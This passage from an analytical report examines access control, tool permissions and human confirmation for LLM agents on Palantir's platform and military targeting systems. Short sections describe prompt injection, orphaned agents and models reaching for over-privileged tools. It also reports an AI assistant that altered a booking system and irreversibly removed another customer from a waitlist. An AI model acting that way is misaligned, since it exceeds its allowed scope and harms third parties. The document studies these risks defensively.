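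A rule allows this kind of disclosure if it lets the agent read any record that the requester may not read, because the agent can then act as a confused deputy for that requester. Under owner's rights, D and E are such records, and under the service identity, D is. The intersection never allows any, because it contains only records the requester may read. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents permissions as a graph, with a link from each user or program to each resource it may use. In that graph, the danger is a link from the agent to D with no matching link from the planner.

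At Tymshare, limiting the compiler to the permissions it shared with the customer would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, since customers presumably had no right to write to the statistics file. The planner has the same difficulty, because she has good reason to learn that the eastern road is dangerous beyond the boundary, even if she is not allowed to read the reports that show it.

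Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics and one supplied by the customer to write the debugging output. On Palantir's platform, a builder could approximate this with a small Logic function that runs with its project's permissions, reads D and returns only "open" or "closed" for each road. The rest of the agent would run with the planner's permissions. The planner would not receive the neighbouring division's reports, but the division would have to accept that "closed" tells her something about them.

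Delegated identity can also let whoever built the agent misuse the user's permissions. If a sergeant with narrow permissions builds a route assistant, a general opens it, and the application is unrestricted, the sergeant's code can run queries with the general's permissions and save the results where the sergeant can read them. Palantir cites this kind of privilege escalation as a reason to restrict applications. The restrictions help only if the sergeant cannot loosen them alone. The section on who decides the configuration covers this.

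The intersection also does not stop prompt injection, in which a model treats text in retrieved material as an instruction. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) class it as a variant of the confused deputy problem, because the model acts on hostile text with the user's authority. The user does hold the permissions in that case, so the action passes the test above.

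### Scoped credentials and Ontology MCP

Palantir's newer agent software, still in beta, lets programmers start from templates for agent software by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and publish the result as a function on the platform, according to Palantir's *Pro-code agents*. Palantir's *Scoped permissions* explains that the platform automatically provides credentials limited to the agent's scope, so programmers do not put a password or token in the code. This leaves no secret in the code for someone to copy into another program. The scope still has to be right, because an agent with credentials for D can read D however well those credentials are protected.

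Palantir recommends Ontology MCP for agents that several people share. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI programs to data and tools. According to Palantir's *Ontology MCP (OMCP)*, the feature turns an application's object types, action types and queries into tools that an agent can find and use. The application's restrictions limit what the agent can do with them. An administrator could use the feature to give the convoy assistant access to routes and threat reports but not personnel files.

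Palantir MCP is for people who build on the platform. It has more than 70 tools for building and changing things such as object types, but it cannot write the data inside the Ontology. Palantir advises developers to use it under their own identity on their own machines. The agent then has the developer's access, and the organisation has to secure the developer's machine too.

Ontology MCP works with both delegated and service identities, so using it does not by itself determine whose permissions apply. An administrator who sets it up with a service user could still give the planner a way to reach D. For work without a user, Palantir recommends a narrowly scoped service identity but warns customers not to treat it as "equivalent to every user's permissions". An organisation that needs row-level permissions for each user should have users sign in or explicitly design the agent to act on their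 behalf.

Palantir also cautions that connecting Ontology MCP to a model hosted outside AIP makes the customer's data available to an outside program. Even with a correct token, the records could go to a program on a network that should not have them.

### An agent that runs overnight

Suppose the convoy assistant checks every route at 02:00 and prepares a summary for the morning. Nobody is signed in, so the assistant has no current user's permissions to use.

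Automate uses the owner's permissions. If the major owns the automation, the overnight agent can draw on all five groups of records unless something else limits it. The platform's edit history also lists the major as the person who made any changes, even though the agent made them.

Ownership can change during routine maintenance. Palantir says that anyone who edits an automation's condition or effects must first become its owner. If the planner takes over the automation to adjust the summary, the next run uses her permissions and loses access to D and E. The summary might then report no threats beyond the boundary because the agent can no longer read about them.

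A customer, msheehan, reported such a problem in *Automate*, a thread on Palantir's user forum. An automation that called an AI agent could behave differently depending on who had last saved the automation. The reply confirmed that, at the time, agent functions could run only with a user's permissions. It suggested a service user as a workaround and said that support for project permissions was planned. The thread shows that the problem occurs in practice, but not how common it is or whether any military customer has had it.

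An automation can also belong to a service user. Palantir's *Third-party application ownership* recommends this for continuity when staff leave or are away. Later edits require the application's ID and secret, which makes an accidental change of identity less likely. However, the application must be "unscoped", so its restrictions no longer limit the agent, and only the service user's own permissions do. For the convoy assistant, an administrator would have to limit that account to B, C and D, or to B and C if only the planner will read the summary.

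Palantir's *Foundry third-party application & API guidance* strongly recommends that applications using service accounts switch to acting on behalf of individual users where possible. An overnight run is a reasonable exception, since there may be no individual to act for.

Whether the planner can read the summary also depends on how it is delivered. Automate checks each recipient's permissions before sending a notification. If a function writes the notification, the recipient must be allowed to see every object the function used, so the planner would not receive one based on D. If the agent instead saves its summary as a new record, access depends only on that record's permissions. Sending a notification is safer, but the planner would need some other way to learn that a message had been withheld.

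### An agent shared by several units

A planner in the neighbouring division who uses the same assistant is allowed to read B and D but not C, the reverse of the first planner's access to threat reports.

If the platform intersects permissions for each user, the first planner's requests can reach B and C, and the second planner's can reach B and D. If it uses the service identity, both planners' requests can reach B, C and D, so each planner may receive the other division's reports. A shared service account could safely use only the records that both planners may read. That leaves B, which covers roads and fuel levels but not threats. Each additional unit can shrink this safe set further and adds to the records needed to serve everyone.

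A drawback of the per-user rule is that two planners can ask the same question about the same road and get different recommendations. Palantir regards different results for different users as the intended behaviour of its functions, which is appropriate for protecting data. But officers coordinating a convoy across the boundary would need to know that their assistants worked from different reports. Otherwise, they might take one planner's result that the road is clear as confirmation of the other's.

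People other than the signed-in user can read a shared screen. If a general signs in at an operations centre, others in front of the display may not have the general's permissions. Palantir suggests application restrictions for this case because they can guarantee that an application in a control room never shows sensitive content, whoever signs in.

An agent that stores notes from earlier conversations can also pass data from one user to another. If it reads C for the first planner, saves a note and reuses that note for the second, the second planner learns what is in C even though every database query was permitted. Palantir forbids outside applications from reading data with one user's token and showing it to another user. To comply, an agent would have to keep each user's notes separate.

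When a Logic function runs with the user's permissions, users can see only the logs of their own runs, but when it runs with the project's permissions, everyone with access to the project can see its logs. Palantir's *Log permissions* warns that more detailed logs do not inherit the markings of the data used. An administrator has to choose markings that suit the most sensitive data the agent might access. If the administrator chooses none and log access is on, people with edit rights on the agent could read threat reports in its logs that they could not open directly.

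The same questions apply to agents that staff share on GenAI.mil, which the section on who decides the configuration covers.

### An agent that calls another agent

A convoy assistant might pass part of its work to an intelligence agent. Suppose the assistant runs under the intersection rule for the original planner, so it can read B and C. The intelligence agent's service identity can access C, D and E.

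The convoy assistant requests everything relevant to the eastern road. The intelligence agent uses its own permissions and returns a summary that draws on D and E, which the convoy assistant passes to the planner. Her permissions applied to the convoy assistant but not to the intelligence agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a confused deputy failure between agents and describes language models as particularly susceptible, because developers generally do not train them to question a prompt sender's authority.

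The remedy is to pass the planner's identity and the first agent's limits along with the request. The intelligence agent could then use only what falls within every set in the chain:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} ∩ {C, D, E} = {C}

Each additional agent can only keep this set the same or make it smaller. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that enforce this cryptographically, so that passing them on cannot add permissions. But the intelligence agent may no longer be worth calling, because the first agent could already read C and the call adds at most better analysis.

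Whether Palantir's software keeps the planner's permissions through such a chain depends on the components. A Logic function in its default mode would presumably keep them if the agent that calls it runs as the planner. A function that uses its project's permissions would apply those instead of the planner's, except in the check on markings. If the first agent runs as a service user, the next component may receive only that service user's identity. It could then apply the planner's limits only if a programmer has arranged to send her identity separately.

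*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also describes orphaned agents, which continue running after the agent that started them has stopped. If headquarters shuts down the convoy assistant, a helper with its own service account could keep querying threat reports. Cutting off every helper might disrupt another headquarters, which may be using the same one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* reports a design called VERA that withdraws authority link by link and keeps a shared agent available while at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid. The intelligence agent could then keep working for the neighbouring division after the convoy assistant's authority to use it had ended.

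## What the model may do

An assistant that reads only permitted records can still do harm if it sends the wrong order. An executable action is an operation that the platform's software carries out in response to a request in the model's output. A tool call that closes the northern route in the platform's records is an executable action, but a reply advising the planner to close it is not.

These actions come in four grades, according to how far their effects reach:

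- Fetching data adds records to the model's input and changes nothing else.
- Drafting a proposal stores a suggested change that has no force until someone accepts it.
- Changing a record alters what other people and programs treat as official.
- Sending an instruction outside the platform affects people or machines that the platform may be unable to call back.

Drafting a movement order counts as a proposal even though the software stores the draft in the transport company's record, because the company does not act on drafts. Submitting the order changes the official record. If the company receives its orders through another system, submitting also sends an instruction outside the platform. The grade depends partly on human habits, because a draft works as an order if drivers start loading fuel as soon as it appears.

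### AIP's tool types

The person who builds an assistant chooses its tools from a short list. Palantir offers six types, plus an older search tool that it no longer recommends:

- An action tool runs an action type, such as "submit movement order".
- An object query fetches, filters and counts records.
- A function tool runs code stored on the platform, such as a calculation of the fuel a convoy will burn.
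- A command operates another Palantir application on the user's screen, for instance by moving a map to the culvert.
- A variable update changes a value held in the surrounding application, such as the route the planner has selected.
- A request for clarification pauses the agent and asks the user a question, such as which of two battalions she means.

A tool's type does not always show its grade. An object query only fetches data, but what a function does depends on its code. Even a variable update can change the order that the planner is about to submit, if the order form takes its route from that variable.

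Builders also choose how the model calls its tools. The faster mode, native tool calling, allows several calls at once but supports only actions, object queries, functions and variable updates. It doesn't support the tool that pauses to ask a question, though the model can still include a question in its ordinary reply.

### Automatic and confirmed actions

An action tool in Palantir AIP can run automatically or only after the user confirms, according to a reply to AryanThadani02 in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a thread on Palantir's user forum. In the manual setting, the agent fills in the details and the user can change them before confirming. In the automatic setting, the agent applies the action based on its standing instructions and what the user typed. In both settings, the agent asks for any required detail that is missing.

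Suppose the model outputs a call to "submit movement order" that specifies the transport company, the northern route, 12 fuel trucks and a 04:00 departure.

| | Automatic | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner sees first | Nothing to approve | A form showing the company, route, number of trucks and time, all of which she can edit |
| What the platform checks | Permissions and the action's own conditions | The same, applied to the details as she leaves them |
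| If a check fails | No order goes out, and the agent presumably receives an error | No order goes out, and she sees the reason |
| If the checks pass | The order becomes official at once | The order becomes official when she confirms |

The confirmed setting adds a person's review and keeps all of the software's checks. It also gives the planner time to consider a change before others act on it. Palantir's *What is an operational application?* describes a submitted action as a single change that every other user sees immediately. Under the automatic setting, the drivers could be fuelling their trucks before the planner has finished reading the assistant's reply.

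Commands have a separate setting for automatic running, which is off by default, according to Palantir's *Use commands as tools in AIP Agent Studio*. The user instead chooses Approve or Reject. A builder can also fix a command's inputs in advance so the model does not choose them. An agent inside an overnight automation does not run its commands, so a version of the convoy assistant that draws danger areas on a map by day would not draw them at 02:00.

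### Submission criteria

An action's submission criteria are the conditions it must meet when someone submits it. Palantir's *Submission criteria* gives the example of an airline that lets an employee change the aircraft on a flight only if the employee is a flight controller and the aircraft is in operation. Criteria can thus depend on both the user and the data. Builders can combine conditions with "all", "any" or "none", and attach a message that explains a refusal.

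For the movement order, a builder might require that:

1. the user belongs to the convoy planners' group;
2. the route's status is "open";
3. the company has at least as many trucks available as the order requests.

If the company has 10 trucks available, the order for 12 fails under either setting. If it has 15, the order passes even with a bomb in the culvert, because nobody has changed the route's status and the criteria compare recorded values but cannot verify them.

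The builder could catch this case with a better condition, which would require that the route have no unreviewed threat reports. The intelligence staff could keep a count of these reports for each route. If a program had matched the culvert report's grid reference to the road, the order would then wait until somebody had read the report. The check would not depend on how alert the planner was at the end of a night shift.

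Criteria can also require two people. Palantir's software can compare the submitter's user ID with an ID passed to the action, so a builder could store the drafter's ID with each draft and require the submitter to be someone else. The planner could still draft orders, but a colleague would have to submit them.

Every action needs at least one submission criterion. In Palantir's training exercise *Adding Action Security & Submission Criteria*, a new action starts with a criterion that allows only its creator to run it, and the learner deletes that criterion before writing another. The default is cautious, but it offers no protection once a builder replaces it with a loose rule.

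Each action type has its own criteria, so the three conditions above would not apply to a second tool, such as "amend movement order", unless the builder added them there. An administrator also has to decide whether people can edit the records only through actions or also through other routes, such as forms, since Palantir allows both. An edit made through a form would not have to meet the criteria on "submit movement order".

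### Trying a change in a scenario

Palantir's software can hold changes in a scenario, a separate version of the data that shows an action's effects without changing the official records. The assistant could stage two convoy orders this way, one for each road. The northern convoy might take six hours, while the southern one might take 11 and leave no trucks for Thursday's ammunition delivery. The planner would see the conflict with Thursday's delivery before either order became official.

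A scenario shows her more than a confirmation form does, because it shows consequences as well as details. But it includes only consequences that the platform's data and models cover. If no record links the culvert to the northern road, the northern scenario will look fine. Scenarios also go out of date. If she stages the order at 20:00 and applies it at 03:00, another headquarters may have taken the trucks in between, so the platform should check the criteria again when she applies it.

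The platform can stage a message to an outside system only by holding it until the planner applies the scenario. It cannot show her in advance how the recipient will respond, or unsend the message afterwards.

### Connections out of the platform

An action can reach an outside system through a webhook, a preset request to another program. The webhook fixes the destination and form of the request, and the model's output can fill in only the blanks the builder leaves. Administrators approve the outside addresses the platform may contact. They can also limit which marked data may leave through some connections, as the section on readable data described.

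A builder can have the webhook run before or after the platform changes its own records. If the webhook runs first and fails, the platform does not change its records. If it runs afterward and fails, the planner's screen may show an official order that the transport company never received.

Approving an address limits where a message goes, but not what the recipient does with it. If the transport company's system automatically dispatches trucks when a message arrives, permission to send the message amounts to permission to dispatch trucks. A careful administrator would classify the connection by what the receiving system does with the message. Palantir's commercial software provides these controls, but there is no public information on which outbound connections language-model agents on MSS can use.

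### Why a tool's name understates its reach

A tool can start other operations, and these can start more. Its reach therefore includes everything in the chain:

reach of a tool = the tool's own effect + the reach of everything it calls + the reach of everything its changes trigger

Suppose the convoy assistant has an action called "mark route closed". The builder regards it as a note on a map and sets it to run automatically. Another officer has set up an automation that cancels every order on a closed route, and each cancellation sends a message to a civilian haulage firm. If four convoys are due on the northern road, one tool call to close it causes nine operations. It closes the route, cancels four orders and sends four messages outside the platform. The automation also uses its owner's permissions, so the planner may have set off cancellations that she had no right to make herself.

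Confirmation would be of limited help because the form for "mark route closed" would show the route and its new status, and there would be no reason to include the haulage firm.

Functions have a similar problem. In *Agentic Workflows in Foundry*, Palantir warns that a function may start an agent, which then queries data, calls more functions and triggers actions. The function's output may not show the resulting changes. For example, a tool named "check route" could return "clear" after altering a record. A tool can also change after approval, because an agent uses the latest version of a function unless the builder specifies an older one.

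For work that changes many records, Palantir suggests having the agent propose a change in a fixed format, ordinary software apply it, and a person or a test check the outcome. The chain of actions is then easier to follow because the agent changes no records. An administrator would still have to trace which automations the change triggers.

### From detection to strike

The same software design supports far more dangerous instructions than a movement order. In the MSS demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user can go from a detected object to an ordered strike in one interface. Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in March 2026 that staff had previously done this work in "about eight or nine systems" and moved detections between them by hand.

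CSIS attributes the ranking of aircraft and weapons to a recommendation algorithm, which it describes separately from the language-model tools. Most of the language-model uses it reports involve reading information or proposing actions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. The use closest to execution appears in the illustrative 2023 video, in which an analyst started parts of a plan through an assistant.

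*Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publication Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. Janes understands that parts of the company's platform can be automated further, to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on using a phone or tablet.

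In one representative's example, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire control computer over Link 16, a radio data network that NATO forces use to exchange tactical information. The pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, said a human stays in the loop, but the system can adapt "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within the law.

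These are a vendor's statements about its own product, and Rozouvan does not name the armed force in the Link 16 example. They are still good evidence that the platform can send an instruction to an outside system in a targeting task. But they are no evidence that a language model has done so, because the article's account does not mention one and ordinary software can turn a target's coordinates into a Link 16 message.

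The technical gap between the two may be small. Palantir designed action types for both people and software, so an action that an officer triggers with a button can also be given to an agent as a tool. If MSS has a strike-related action type, a builder with the right permissions might be able to add it to an assistant in the same way as a movement order. It is not publicly known whether anyone has done this or whether the military configuration prevents it.

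### The case for confirmation

Officials and companies often answer worries about such systems by pointing to the person who approves the action. The reasoning has four premises:

1. No consequential action happens unless a person confirms it.
2. The person can see what the action will do.
3. The person can tell a bad proposal from a good one in the time available.
4. The person will refuse a bad proposal.

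If all four conditions hold, bad proposals do not get through and the person controls the outcome. If any one fails, the person may still be responsible for an outcome they have little control over.

The first premise fails if the builder chooses the automatic setting or if a confirmed change triggers an unconfirmed one. The second fails when the form omits the consequences, as it did with the haulage firm. An administrator can fix both by tracing what each tool can affect and listing the important effects on the form. The third and fourth premises concern human behaviour, which is harder for an administrator to change.

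Defenders of current practice can reply that no officer approves a strike alone. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* points out that analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review proposals and commanders make the final decision. Having several reviewers helps if they check different things. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 40 percent of bad proposals. If their mistakes are independent, about 6 percent (0.4³) get past all three. If all three rely on the same model-written summary, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and as many as 40 percent could get through.

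### What experiments show about approval

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. One group also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong step, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were reliable.

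Accepting a wrong recommendation resembles approving a bad order on the convoy planner's confirmation form. Suppose her assistant proposes 1,000 orders and ten are dangerous. If she approved bad proposals as often as those students did, six or seven of the ten would go out, compared with all ten under the automatic setting. Confirmation would be worth having, but it would not amount to control over the dangerous orders that still went out.

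Students in a laboratory have little at stake, and a trained officer may well do better. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by the same researchers, tested part of this objection. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer such errors. Military responsibility may have a similar effect, or a much weaker one if a headquarters mainly praises officers for speed.

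Experienced professionals also had the problem in Olson and Sarter's *Management-by-consent in human-machine systems* (2001), which tested something close to a confirmed action. Thirty airline pilots each flew eight simulated descents in which automation proposed steps that they could refuse. Each descent contained a conflict, either between the goals in an air traffic control instruction or in how the automation would carry out the instruction. The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the proposed steps go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict in execution when the automation did more than they expected.

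That last result applies to tools that also trigger changes elsewhere in the system. A planner who thinks "mark route closed" only changes a map is in much the same position as a pilot who does not know what else the flight computer will do. Listing the four resulting cancellations on the form would help her more than telling her to pay closer attention.

People's readiness to accept an AI system's advice also depends on how much they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with help from a human or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result does not measure soldiers' behaviour, but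 it is a reason to doubt that a short introductory course makes someone a better reviewer.

None of these experiments used language models. A language model might make things worse by giving a fluent reason for a bad order, but it might also help, because the planner can ask it for the reports it used. AIP offers a "view reasoning" panel under an assistant's answers. The panel could help her spot a mistake in how the assistant used the five reports it received, but not notice that the culvert report was missing.

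The time available in real operations is largely unknown. According to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, and planners may have prepared targets long before, so this average does not show how long anyone took to approve a target. If fifty teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target.

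The number of reviewers has also fallen. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used MSS to match a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the earlier one drew on more than 2,000. Most of those 2,000 were probably gathering and moving data rather than checking each other's judgment, but some mistakes must have been noticed simply because so many people handled the material.

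RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may start to drive the decisions. The experiments make that worry reasonable, but they do not show that it has happened on MSS. No error rate for human approvers on MSS is public.

For the convoy, submission criteria should enforce everything that can be written as a rule, leaving the planner to review only the rest. If she had to confirm 50 trivial changes a day, she would learn to approve them without reading. With only two movement orders to confirm, each shown beside the relevant threat reports, she would have a real chance of noticing the culvert.

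### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), does not settle how such confirmations should work. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting.

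The directive does not require a person to approve every engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the original 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The Pentagon's public statements describe a stricter standard than the directive's. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official told NOTUS that the Department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which may accurately describe current practice.

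Its distinctions depend on who selects the target. Under the definition that Just Security quotes, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. In the Link 16 example, a person intervenes because the pilot releases the missile. It is less clear who selected the target if software proposed it and a person accepted it after a glance. The experiments on automation bias suggest that accepting a proposed target can be quite a different mental act from selecting one.

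Most autonomous weapon systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some operator-supervised defences against incoming attacks. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that officials can waive most of this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous systems do not need the review, so a confirmation step may help to exempt a system from it.

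The directive also requires the operator's screen to show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For an agent's tools, the first requirement would rule out a form that doesn't show what a confirmed change triggers. The directive also calls for realistic testing, which could in principle include measuring how often operators approve bad proposals.

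But these rules cover only weapon systems. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it doesn't cover the convoy assistant. Targeting software is harder to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and directs force should itself count as a weapon system, since the definition depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Otherwise, the review could cover a missile but not the software that selected its target. However, a broad definition might also include mapping and logistics tools that only contribute to a strike. It would help to test whether any chain of operations from the tool ends in the use of force without another human decision.

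The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was due by 3 September. In July, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update, and no later version appears to be public.

Targeting doctrine may already be changing. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, relays a June 2026 Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a doctrine in April without announcing it. In the blog's account, commanders would supervise strikes that AI initiates and could veto them, sometimes within seconds. The doctrine is unreleased and the account is second-hand, so its wording deserves caution. A veto is a weaker check than a required confirmation in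 that the action goes ahead if a distracted officer does nothing.

Written rules also have to reach the people who build the systems. In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials said that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the Department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition.

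## What least privilege can and cannot prevent

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. For an agent, this means comparing the tool calls the task needs with those the platform would run. A call includes its details, so the same order for a different transport company is a different call.

excess privilege = calls the platform would run − calls the task needs

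A mistaken model or an attacker can misuse any permission that the task doesn't need. But if an administrator grants too few permissions and the platform refuses a call that the task needs, the task fails.

Surapani and colleagues name five levels at which to apply the rule. For the convoy planner's assistant, they would work like this:

- Tool inventory: an assistant that only prepares drafts does not have "submit movement order" on its list at all.
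- Invocation: the assistant cannot draft an order until it has compared the routes.
- Argument: a draft can name only the transport companies that serve this division.
- Data: a search for threat reports returns the date and place but leaves out the informant's name.
- Delegation: a second agent that checks the weather receives the route and nothing else.

Palantir's controls can cover most of these levels. Invocation seems the hardest to cover, because a builder normally chooses the tools once, for all the requests the assistant will handle.

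### Why an agent's needs are hard to predict

A program that prints a fuel report every morning takes the same steps each day, so an administrator can read its code and list the access it needs. An agent's next step depends on what it has just read. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. The task turns out to be summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's workplace chat, so the agent now needs to read other mail and post to the chat. It must then search again for the user's chat name to learn who should receive the summary, so nobody could have written an exact list of permissions before the first step.

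The convoy assistant might need bridge records only on the rare day when a threat report lists the main road as blocked. It will fail on that day unless the builder has given it standing access to those records, which it does not need on any other day. Most builders will probably grant that access, along with access to anything else that might be useful. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the usual result, an agent that can call any of its tools at any time.

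Agents also inherit permissions that were already too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that agents reach data through controls designed for people and ordinary services. It cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. Unused permissions do little harm while their holder ignores them, but an agent may use them. The paper also cites tests across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30 percent of the time.

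*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) explores two remedies. One adds standing instructions to prefer the least privileged tool that is adequate and to retry at the same privilege level before escalating. The other trains the model to treat escalation as a last resort. Either might make excessive requests rarer, but the platform would still run any that the model made. Removing the order submission tool is a safer way to prevent the convoy assistant from submitting orders than asking the model not to use it.

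### Three kinds of failure

Permissions have different effects depending on what went wrong.

| Failure | Convoy example | What permissions can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access set too widely | The assistant can read informants' names, which no convoy task needs | Stop it, once someone narrows the access |
| Correct access used wrongly by a mistaken model | The model confuses two dates and drafts an order for a road that closed last night | Limit which units and roads the order can affect |
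| Correct access used at the prompting of hostile text | A sentence in a captured document steers the model towards a road where an ambush is waiting | Block calls outside the task, but not a bad choice among permitted roads |

### Access that nobody narrowed

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) platform is a documented case of overly broad access. It connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, built the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

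*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports on an internal memo of 5 September 2025 by Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's authorizing official for the NGC2 prototype. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system did not log what they did. Some outside companies' applications had not been through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that the memo also criticised an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

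Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. That does not answer the complaint about access, because software with no flaws in its code can still be set to show all its data to every user. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the company had turned on features that its Lattice software already had but that were not part of the initial prototype. If he is right, Lattice could already restrict access, but the initial prototype did not include those features.

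Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone in early October that many of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and said the right people should have discussed the concerns in person. A discussion might have been quicker, but it would have left outsiders with no record of the problem.

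These replies do not explain how the Army now controls who sees what. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, speaking at an Army conference, apparently in October 2025, described access based on users' attributes, and the data labels it requires, as things the Army still wanted to achieve. By August 2026, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials could point to code scans and risk assessments for every application, and to a test in which the platform automatically quarantined one that behaved oddly. Those measures address the complaint about unverified software but do not show whether a soldier can still open data above his clearance. The Army has continued to expand the system, which reached a third large formation in September, according to DefenseScoop's *III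 Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026).

The memo, as reported, concerned human users, but the same fault would weaken the limits on an agent that acts under a user's delegated identity. If every user may read everything, the user's permissions no longer restrict the agent, and only the agent's own scope limits what it can read.

Access can also become too wide because nobody reviews it. The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined Advana, a Pentagon-wide data store run by the CDAO, which also oversees MSS. For 26 of the 29 users with special privileges, the access forms did not support those privileges. Many forms lacked signatures, and the forms for 14 contractors had expired, one as early as May 2019. The CDAO had also connected 78 of 387 non-financial source systems without the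 required data-sharing agreements.

The auditors could not tell from the paperwork whether these people still needed their access. A senior official responding for the CDAO said that more than 10,000 Advana users could manage data connections and that there was a practical limit to reviewing them all. The auditors answered that their recommendation covered only the privileged users. When they published the audit, 10 of their 12 recommendations remained unresolved. If agents received their own accounts, the same office would have even more accounts to review.

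### Correct access and a mistaken model

Narrow permissions can limit the damage from a model's mistakes, though they do not make mistakes less frequent. Suppose the convoy assistant is allowed to order up to 12 trucks from one company. A misread date could then send 12 trucks down the wrong road. If the assistant could order trucks from the whole division, the same mistake might send 200.

Some apparent model errors are partly permission errors. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user in Australia. It altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Australia's cyber security agency presented this as an agent reaching a goal by an unintended shortcut. But a customer's assistant should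 not have had permission to remove another customer, and a narrower permission would have prevented the removal whatever the model's output.

The convoy planner's case is harder because her assistant needs permission to propose roads and trucks, and that permission also lets it propose the wrong ones. If the records list both roads as open and the model picks the more dangerous one, the order meets the submission criteria, and only a person or a better model can catch the mistake.

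### Hostile text in a retrieved document

Prompt injection is possible because the builder's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved documents all reach the model as a single text. Software can label the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight, but a model may still follow an instruction in a document as though the user had typed it. Palantir's practice of placing retrieved text in the system prompt may increase the risk.

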